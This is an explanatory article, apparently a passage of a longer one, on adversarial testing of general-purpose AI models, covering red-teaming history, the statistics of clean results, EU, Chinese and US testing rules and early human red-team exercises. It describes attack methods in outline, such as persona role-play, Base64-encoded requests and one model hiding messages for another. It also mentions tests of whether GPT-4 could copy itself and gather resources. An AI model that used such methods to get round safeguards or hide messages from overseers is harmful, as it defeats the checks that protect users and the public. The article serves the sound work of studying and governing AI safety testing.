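# Adversarial testing of general-purpose AI models to find which safeguards they need

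## What adversarial testing is

Adversarial testing of an AI model is an attempt to make the model behave harmfully, or to show that it could help someone cause harm. AI companies do this testing themselves and also bring in outsiders, often before they release a model, and they use the results to decide which protections the model needs. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies to conduct and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

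A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. This definition is close to the legal one in *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission. The EU kept the legal definition when it amended the Act in July 2026, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The generality of these models makes them hard to test. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can list most of the ways it can go wrong, because there are fairly few. Nobody can write such a list for a model that debugs code, answers chemistry questions and chats with lonely teenagers, so testers have to search for its failures.

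A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely. For example, developers train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, remove dangerous material from the training data, and restrict access. Red teaming is adversarial testing by people or programs that act as attackers, though many writers use "red teaming" and "adversarial testing" interchangeably.

Unlike adversarial testing, an ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, chosen to resemble what people normally ask of a model, and its result is an average. It is useful to know that a model answers 97% of medical questions correctly, but that average gives almost no information about what happens when someone spends an afternoon trying to get the model to do something terrible. Even a fixed list of harmful requests falls short, because it does not change in response to the model's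 answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report an example from the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In earlier work with fixed tests, they had found that a simple safeguard was effective. It consisted of a few conversations, placed before the user's first message, that showed how the model should behave. But when people attacked the model in open conversation, the version with the safeguard was not significantly harder to break than the version without it.

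### Two questions

Adversarial testing can answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what harm a model could do without safeguards, which determines the safeguards it needs. The second is whether the model still does that harm with the safeguards in place, which shows the developer whether they are sufficient.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is an early example of a company testing a model both before and after adding most of its safeguards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document on the model's risks, that compares the two versions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but given it minimal safeguards, while GPT-4-launch had the added safeguards. Testers found that GPT-4-early posed increased risks in areas such as finding websites that sell illegal goods and planning attacks. So OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and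 trained classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help detect misuse. GPT-4-launch behaved much more safely in most cases, though OpenAI acknowledged that its protections "remain brittle in some cases".

The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. If that was right, GPT-4 did not yet need a safeguard against self-copying.

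Checking that the released product refuses is not enough, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the dangerous ability. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not be able to give useful instructions. If it can't, the refusal hardly matters, but if it can, the refusal may be the only thing keeping the instructions from the user, so it matters a great deal how easily someone can get round it. This distinction is most important for models that anyone can download. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers have full access to the insides of such a model and that the developer cannot fix its vulnerabilities after release.

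### Where the term comes from

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems and report the weaknesses. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" to test their own networks in much the same way.

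Adversarial testing takes its working methods from computer security, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker, follows agreed rules of engagement, and discloses its findings through set procedures. AI developers adopted the term "red team" before they adopted much of this discipline, and repairing the flaws that testers find is harder in AI. Programmers can often repair a software flaw with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues stress that many flaws in AI models have no known repair. For example, researchers have tried for over a decade to stop doctored images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. A developer who finds such a flaw often has to build protection around the model instead, which is one reason the tests lead to a list of safeguards more often than to a list of fixes.

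People were proposing red teams for AI well before chatbots became popular. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether red teams could find most of the serious vulnerabilities or whether there were too many places to attack. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers run red team exercises. It defined such an exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods, and others later reused this definition. By the end of 2021, AI red teams existed mostly inside large industry and government laboratories, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021).

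The two papers that established red teaming for language models, which produce text, came out in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write questions to provoke another. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to do the attacking. Both papers cite an earlier project, from 2021, in which paid workers tried to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, eventually more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses the 2020 definition word for word and warns that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

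The US government took up the term in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". This clearly resembles the 2020 wording, but the order says only that red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, which a security professional would regard as an essential requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* drew attention to this change, and Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) reported that in AI the term had come to cover any programme that lets users hunt for bad outputs.

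The order also treated a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. Its category for models that pose serious security risks, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, included models even if their developers supplied them with safeguards.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The US standards agency, NIST, still gives the same definition word for word in its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, citing one of its own publications as the source.

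Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming in AI has shrunk to hunting for flaws in a finished model. It began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether anyone should carry it out. This history seems right, and the narrower practice has a real limit, because a team that receives a finished model and a list of harms to look for is badly placed to ask whether the company should have built the model.

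### What a clean result is worth

In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it later admitted that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in Perez et al.).

Adversarial testing can show that a model gives a certain kind of dangerous help, but it cannot establish that the model never does. That would be a claim about every request anyone could type, and the supply of possible requests is practically endless, so even ten thousand refusals would not prove it. One counterexample refutes it, and other people can usually rerun the request to check. A successful attack shows that the model can fail in a certain way, but not how often it will or how much damage would follow. It is still enough for a developer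 to know that there is something to deal with, whereas finding no successful attacks may simply mean that the developer looked in the wrong places.

How little do the refusals establish? If the testers choose their requests at random, statistics gives an exact answer. Let *p* be the unknown share of requests on which the model fails. The chance that one random request passes without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent ones all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a perfect record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

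(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*.

Doctors call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not show that the drug is harmless. The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, and drug regulators require companies to apply it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

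If a model passes 3,000 random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A product with hundreds of millions of users could receive 10 million requests of the same kind, and a model within that bound could still produce up to 10,000 failures.

| Clean random trials | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Failures that this allows in 10 million requests |
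|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the public sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals. A model that fails once in a thousand requests has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the roughly 3,000 needed to test for a failure rate of 0.1%. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A company can probably tolerate one rude joke per thousand attempts to provoke one, but probably not one usable set of weapon instructions per thousand attempts.

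The bound also depends on what counts as a trial, since a hundred runs of one task are not equivalent to one run each of a hundred tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' own documents and found that the units differed. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Google report on Gemini counted tasks with 5 to 30 attempts. When a company reports 0% without giving the number of trials, a reader cannot be sure that there were no failures, since the figure may be rounded.

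All of this assumes that requests arrive at random, but attackers don't choose theirs that way. Suppose one request in a million has an odd framing that defeats the model every time. A test of 3,000 random requests will miss it 99.7% of the time, and the 0.1% bound will still be true, since the real rate is a thousand times lower. But an attacker who discovers the framing will use it in every request, so the model's failure rate for that attacker will be 100%.

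Attackers also learn from refusals, so they can aim each attempt better than the last, and they can keep trying. Even someone who tried requests at random, against a model that fails on 0.1% of them, would have a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts.

Perez and colleagues measured how much more often a chatbot gives offensive replies when questions are designed to provoke them. They first had a model write half a million questions without instructing it to be provocative, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. They then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for each offensive reply, and the same chatbot's rate rose above 40%. The question-writing model had mostly settled on a single type of question that worked, much as a human attacker would.

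A clean result is evidence about "the distribution of tested cases", so no formula converts a number of clean trials into a failure rate against an attacker. The testers' skill, the time they had, and the access the developer gave them are a better guide to what a clean adversarial test is worth.

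## Deciding which harms to test for

Testers mostly find the kinds of harm they look for, and they never have time to look for everything, so someone has to choose which harms to test for before testing starts. For years AI companies made this choice alone, and many chose narrowly. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

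### The duty in EU law

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has partly determined which harms companies must test for. Under Article 55(1)(a), in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (usually the company that developed it) must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing aimed at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The provider doesn't have to test for every harm the model could do, but it must look for systemic risks and reduce them.

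The duty applies to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such abilities are hard to measure, so *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to do that many. GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all exceed this threshold, according to CSET. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent abilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

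The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before it has a finished model to test. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model does not belong in the category.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

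The word "specific" excludes risks that less advanced models also pose. If an old model that runs on a laptop can already write convincing spam, then spam is not a risk specific to the most advanced models. The category also changes as the best models improve, because abilities that once counted as high-impact become ordinary. The Commission has to adjust the 10²⁵ figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

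Article 55 refers to standardised methods, but there are no official standards for testing these models. As of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The main guide is instead the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 after a drafting process led by thirteen independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter describes how to turn a general concern into a specific test.

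Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission maintains that it adds no obligations to those in the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Parliament's briefing explains that only official standards can give companies a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they are obeying the law. The Code's drafters also warned that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore seems to have been mistaken when it wrote that signatories would get this presumption.

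Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported it. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, so its partial refusal does not affect testing.

### From a risk to a test

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process.

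The company starts by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and harm to animals. The company then asks which of these risks meet the legal definition of a systemic risk. It also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it.

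Four risks stay on the list whatever the company concludes:

- A model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident with such materials.
- People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.
- A model could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

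A weapons or cyber risk counts if the model makes an attack much easier to attempt or much more damaging. Loss of control needs no human attacker, so testers have to examine what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The four compulsory risks will probably get most of the testing, since a company can justify leaving out any of the others. For example, child sexual abuse imagery is among the Code's examples, but a company could argue that much less advanced models can also produce it, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

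"Cyber offence" is too broad to test directly, so signatories write risk scenarios, which are accounts of how a given harm could come about through the model. Before designing the tests, they also gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, from incident records, published research, interviews with experts and studies of what rival models can do. The Code has only one sentence on how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, and it specifies only that both should be "appropriate".

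This leaves companies a lot of room in choosing scenarios, which matter more than their brief treatment suggests. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario could. If the only attacker a company imagines is a bored teenager, its testers need to do no more than that teenager could. A company that wanted reassuring results could therefore get them by choosing scenarios with weak attackers, without changing the tests themselves.

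Scenarios cover only what their writers imagined, so signatories must also include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed hypothesis and look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". There is no minimum amount. Open-ended testing is the part of the process most like red teaming in the older sense. It is also probably the easiest part to cut when a release date is close, because nobody can show what it would have found.

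#### Tiers, triggers and exemptions

A test result is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. For each of the four compulsory risks, signatories must therefore define risk tiers, measurable levels of ability, and describe the safeguards a model would need at each tier. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the company always has a next tier to watch for. The company must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's ability and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release the model.

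The companies choose the tiers themselves, and CSET points out that tolerance for risk varies. A signatory may revise its Safety and Security Framework, the document that contains the tiers, as long as it records what it changed and why. It must then give the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company could still lower its standards before a launch, but it could not hide this from the regulator. CSET is therefore only partly right that writing the criteria down in advance stops a company from adjusting them to suit a particular release.

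Full testing is slow, and a model can change a great deal during training, so signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance. A trigger might be a date, a certain amount of training computation, a new stage of development, or the model getting access to new tools or users. These tests are often automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead the company to do a full assessment early.

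A company doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

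The exemption is sensible for a company that releases a slightly smaller version of a model it has already tested thoroughly. Its weak point is the choice of reference model. A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full process. It can also serve if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore skip outside testing because it resembles an old one that never had any. The comparison also relies on benchmarks rather than adversarial testing.

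### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at writing and analysing software. The developer's staff write a scenario in which four petty criminals with ordinary computer skills use the model to break into a regional hospital's network and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. Surgeons cancel operations. The criminals then repeat the attack on dozens of other hospitals. The repetition matters because an attack on one hospital would be terrible but hardly systemic.

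A plan for testing this could look as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Four people with ordinary computer skills, €20,000 and three months |
| Target | A regional hospital with typical security and a small IT staff |
| Help needed | Finding a weakness, turning it into a working attack, reaching the records system, and staying unnoticed until the end |
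| Test | A version of the model with the fewest safeguards makes 20 attempts on imitation hospital networks, which are cut off from the internet and have working alarms |
| Lower threshold | The model completes any three of the four steps in at least one attempt |
| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Filters on requests for these kinds of help, monitoring of accounts, and full access only for vetted security professionals |
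| Upper threshold | The model completes all four steps in at least one attempt |
| Safeguards at the upper threshold | No general release; access only for selected organisations that defend networks |

To choose the actor, the developer needs an idea of what such an attack normally takes. The Code's glossary describes a serious attacker without government backing as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code uses this profile to decide how well a company should protect its model from theft, but the developer can also use it to ask a fairly specific question about misuse, which is whether the model lets four amateurs do what would otherwise take such a team.

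The list of help needed includes only what the gang lacks. Testers could spend a day finding out whether the model will write a ransom note, but the gang can write its own, so a model that refused only the note would leave the hospital no safer.

The test uses a version of the model with few safeguards because refusals would hide what the model can do. The imitation networks have alarms because real hospitals have them, and a model that succeeds only without alarms is less of a threat. The team should include someone who has run a hospital's computer systems. It should also have enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.

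The threshold for adding safeguards is set below a complete attack to leave a safety margin. A model that manages three steps out of four may need only a software update or a clever user to manage the last. Even if a model completed no attacks in 20 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit, from the arithmetic behind the rule of three). At that rate, a gang that let the model try ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

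The choice of safeguards also depends on who else wants the ability. A hospital's own security staff would want a tool that finds the weakness before criminals do, so training the model to refuse all such requests would hurt defenders as well as criminals. The plan therefore restricts access to the ability instead of removing it. After adding the safeguards, the developer would have to attack the protected version in a separate test.

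The plan has many gaps. The model works alone in the test, but the gang in the scenario would be steering it, and the developer would need a trial with human participants to find out how well. A government's hackers would have far more skill and money, and the model might help them in different ways, so the developer would need a separate scenario for them. A real company would probably write several scenarios for cyber offence alone.

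### Question banks in China, voluntary tests in the United States

China leaves companies much less to decide. Its technical standard TC260-003, from February 2024, lists 31 risks for services that offer generative AI to the public. The list starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Each company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. When assessors draw 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A third bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national version of the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

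The advantages of this approach are that the tests are cheap, a regulator can check the results, and every company faces the same pass marks. The bank of questions that the model should answer is particularly useful because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

But the method suits only some harms. A model with a 95% refusal rate still answers one request in twenty, which is far too many when the requests are for help with weapons. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot displays, while the EU's four compulsory risks mostly concern what somebody could do with the model or what the model could do by itself. Companies can also train their models on questions like those in the banks, although updating the questions regularly, as the standard recommends, helps.

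The US government has chosen a very narrow scope. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). President Trump had ordered the framework in an executive order of 2 June. The tests are voluntary for companies and are supposed to take place before a model's wide release.

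Testing thoroughly for a single harm has some merit, and governments have a lot of their own expertise in hacking. But a model that was useless at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens would appear safe in these tests. The tests are also voluntary, and companies have less reason to take part the more they have to hide.

### When the test is a crime

Criminal law is the obstacle to testing image models for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who gets past a model's safeguards has created an illegal image. In the UK, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing this material even when they did it to test a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). As a result, the images often came to light only after someone had made them and put them online.

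In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" check before release whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images. These testers could include technology firms and child protection charities, as the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The proposal was an amendment to a wider policing bill, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

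The Act lets a government minister permit relevant organisations to possess image generators of this kind for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the generators can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. This does not protect a developer without permission, however well-meaning. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June 2026, as the law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so a developer would need to confirm that the defence is in force and covers it before running any tests.

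The problem has become more pressing in the EU, where a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Providers have a strong reason to find out whether their safeguards work, but the most direct test, trying to generate the material, may be illegal.

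A recital (a passage explaining a law's purpose) in the European Union's amending law allows for red teaming that checks whether a system complies with the ban. But this depends on each member state's own law providing a defence for people who handle the material legitimately, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in the next. A company with offices in both would do well to consult a lawyer before testing.

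### Is the model the right thing to test?

Imagine a benefits office that uses a general-purpose model to draft decisions on people's claims. Every draft is polite and nearly all are correct, so the staff come to trust them and approve 200 a day without reading them. The office then closes its telephone line to save money, and the few people with wrong decisions have nobody to complain to. Red teamers could attack the underlying model for a year without finding this harm, because it comes from how the office uses the model.

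Majumdar and colleagues worry about cases like this. They criticize testing only finished models, partly because it neglects what happens when models, users and institutions interact. They propose red teaming the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement, with tests of the model as only one part. Either of two questions they propose might have prevented some of the benefits office's problems. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely on the product too much.

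One argument for testing the model is that its developer is often better equipped to do the work than its customers are. Developers of general-purpose models should take on the risk assessments for which they have much more information or capability than others in the chain, as Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The benefits office has no version of the model without safeguards, no access to the training data and no virologists on its staff. The developer may have all three. It can also fix a problem once, so that thousands of customers don't each have to.

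Rules for models also tend to affect people outside the jurisdiction that sets them. CSET points out that training a model above the EU's threshold costs so much that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction. A safeguard that a developer adds to satisfy European regulators may therefore protect people in Brazil too.

The Code partly answers the objection. It applies to models rather than the products that contain them, but signatories must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the people or places that the model might affect. But developers can't foresee everything. A developer may well expect public bodies to use its model for paperwork without knowing that one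 of them is about to disconnect its telephones.

Whether it is better to test the model itself or the product built on it depends on the harm. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, nearly any product that lets people talk to it freely will carry the same danger, so the developer should test the model itself. The same is true of most cyber offence. Manipulation is less clear-cut, because a model that is merely persuasive in a test could do much more damage in an app that remembers its users and talks to them every night. For discrimination, overreliance and bad public services, Majumdar and colleagues are right that testing the model alone will miss most of the harm, and the organisation that deploys it has to do much of the testing.

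The worst outcome would be for a model's developer and the organization using it to each assume that the other had tested for a harm. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep track of important risks even when they can't yet measure them, and to report risk factors to the companies that build on their models. For example, a developer that has tested only for weapons and hacking risks could at least tell a benefits office using its model that it hasn't tested for other harms.

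## Testing by people

Once a developer has decided which harms to look for, it can ask people to attack the model by hand. The testers talk to the model, try to get something harmful out of it, write down what happened and try again. The work is slow, expensive and sometimes distressing, but developers still use it because people notice kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

### Three early exercises

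In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. The testers had to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They got a short list of example topics but could choose their own. At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one. The second reply doubled the chance of catching a bad one, and the testers' choices gave Anthropic data for training safeguards. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

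The researchers randomly assigned testers models of three sizes and four levels of protection, without telling them which model they had. Across 38,961 attacks, the models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they got bigger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend. The hardest system to break wrote 16 answers to each message and offered only the two that scored as least harmful, although it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

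Random assignment makes these comparisons fairly trustworthy, but the coverage was patchy. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Some testers, who earned a fixed sum per batch, reused one template with a few words changed. The researchers saw no attempts to make the models write malicious code, even though the models had learned some programming. When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they found that one model would play a malevolent character if asked, a type of attack missing from the data.

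OpenAI used its outside experts instead of a crowd to test GPT-4. The experts tried early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. They found that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then tested whether the model could disguise a message for another model to decode, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI had asked the experts for qualitative findings, so the exercise is a poor source of failure rates.

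The third exercise was public. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked eight models over two and a half days in August 2023. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* notes that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. ITPro Today reported that 76% of submitted attempts to make a model produce faulty maths succeeded, compared with 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information.

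Those percentages don't measure how often the models failed, because contestants presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, out of more than 17,000 they produced. Readers can't use the results to rank the companies either. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, others supplied whole products with extra layers of protection, and the published conversations carry no company labels, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

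The organisers learned more from how people succeeded. The most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a topic. A model would often agree with a confident user who was wrong, so people could mislead it by accident.

### Testers, brief and access

OpenAI now chooses testers to suit the model. It prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Ideally, testing in each area starts with a hypothesis about who could do what harm to whom. Internal staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen them.

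Microsoft's red team also starts from the harm and works backwards to the attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. The researchers say that the same model is much riskier when summarising patient records than when helping someone write stories. They also advise against spending time on attacks that only work on more capable models. For example, a small model that can't read Base64 will not follow harmful instructions written in it.

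Testers can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without mentioning gender, ran each request 50 times, and recorded by hand the genders of the bosses and secretaries it drew. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, yet most research assumes an attacker.

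The testers' brief can be open, which suits a search for unknown risks, or structured, naming the harms, the attackers and the format for results. Ganguli and colleagues could have elicited code-related attacks by mentioning code in their instructions, but they worried that more direction would make people less creative. Giving some testers a structured brief and others an open one is probably a sensible compromise.

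Testers also need access to the right version of the model. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | It is often harder to use and may not show the model's full ability |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals work, and what later training has added to its abilities | The finished product will behave differently |
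| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the software around it | Whether the filters work too | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the finished product will have |
| After release | How the whole product stands up to attack | The public already has it |

Testers can use a programming interface, which lets them send many requests automatically, or the ordinary product, which shows them what customers will see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side.

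### Recording and rating

A tester normally records the exact request and response, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for the rating. A developer needs all of this to reproduce the failure and decide whether to fix it before other failures.

People often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded at all. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the original tester's. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect from luck:

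κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale, rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and reached 0.55 when they also left out the original testers. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters agree about 75% of the time (0.5 + 0.49 × 0.5). For the other quarter, the result depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output is harmful.

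Some of the disagreement comes from ignorance. The researchers realised that they needed someone who knew about explosives to judge how dangerous an answer about making a bomb was. Microsoft uses automated judges for simple matters such as hate speech, but it has turned to specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to require more expertise as models improve. This is a strong reason to involve human experts, since a non-specialist may be alarmed by an answer that is useless in practice or overlook a dull one that contains the step an attacker was missing.

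Written rules help too. When DEF CON held a second exercise in 2024, AI Village, the community of security researchers that organised it, asked for full reports on flaws in a single model. In its *Rubric*, AI Village told reviewers to grade each report partly on whether the flaw violated the model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how it should behave. The developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts were available for disputes, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the developer's panel also paid cash for reports that showed the model's documentation needed to change.

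### Scoring the request separately from the response

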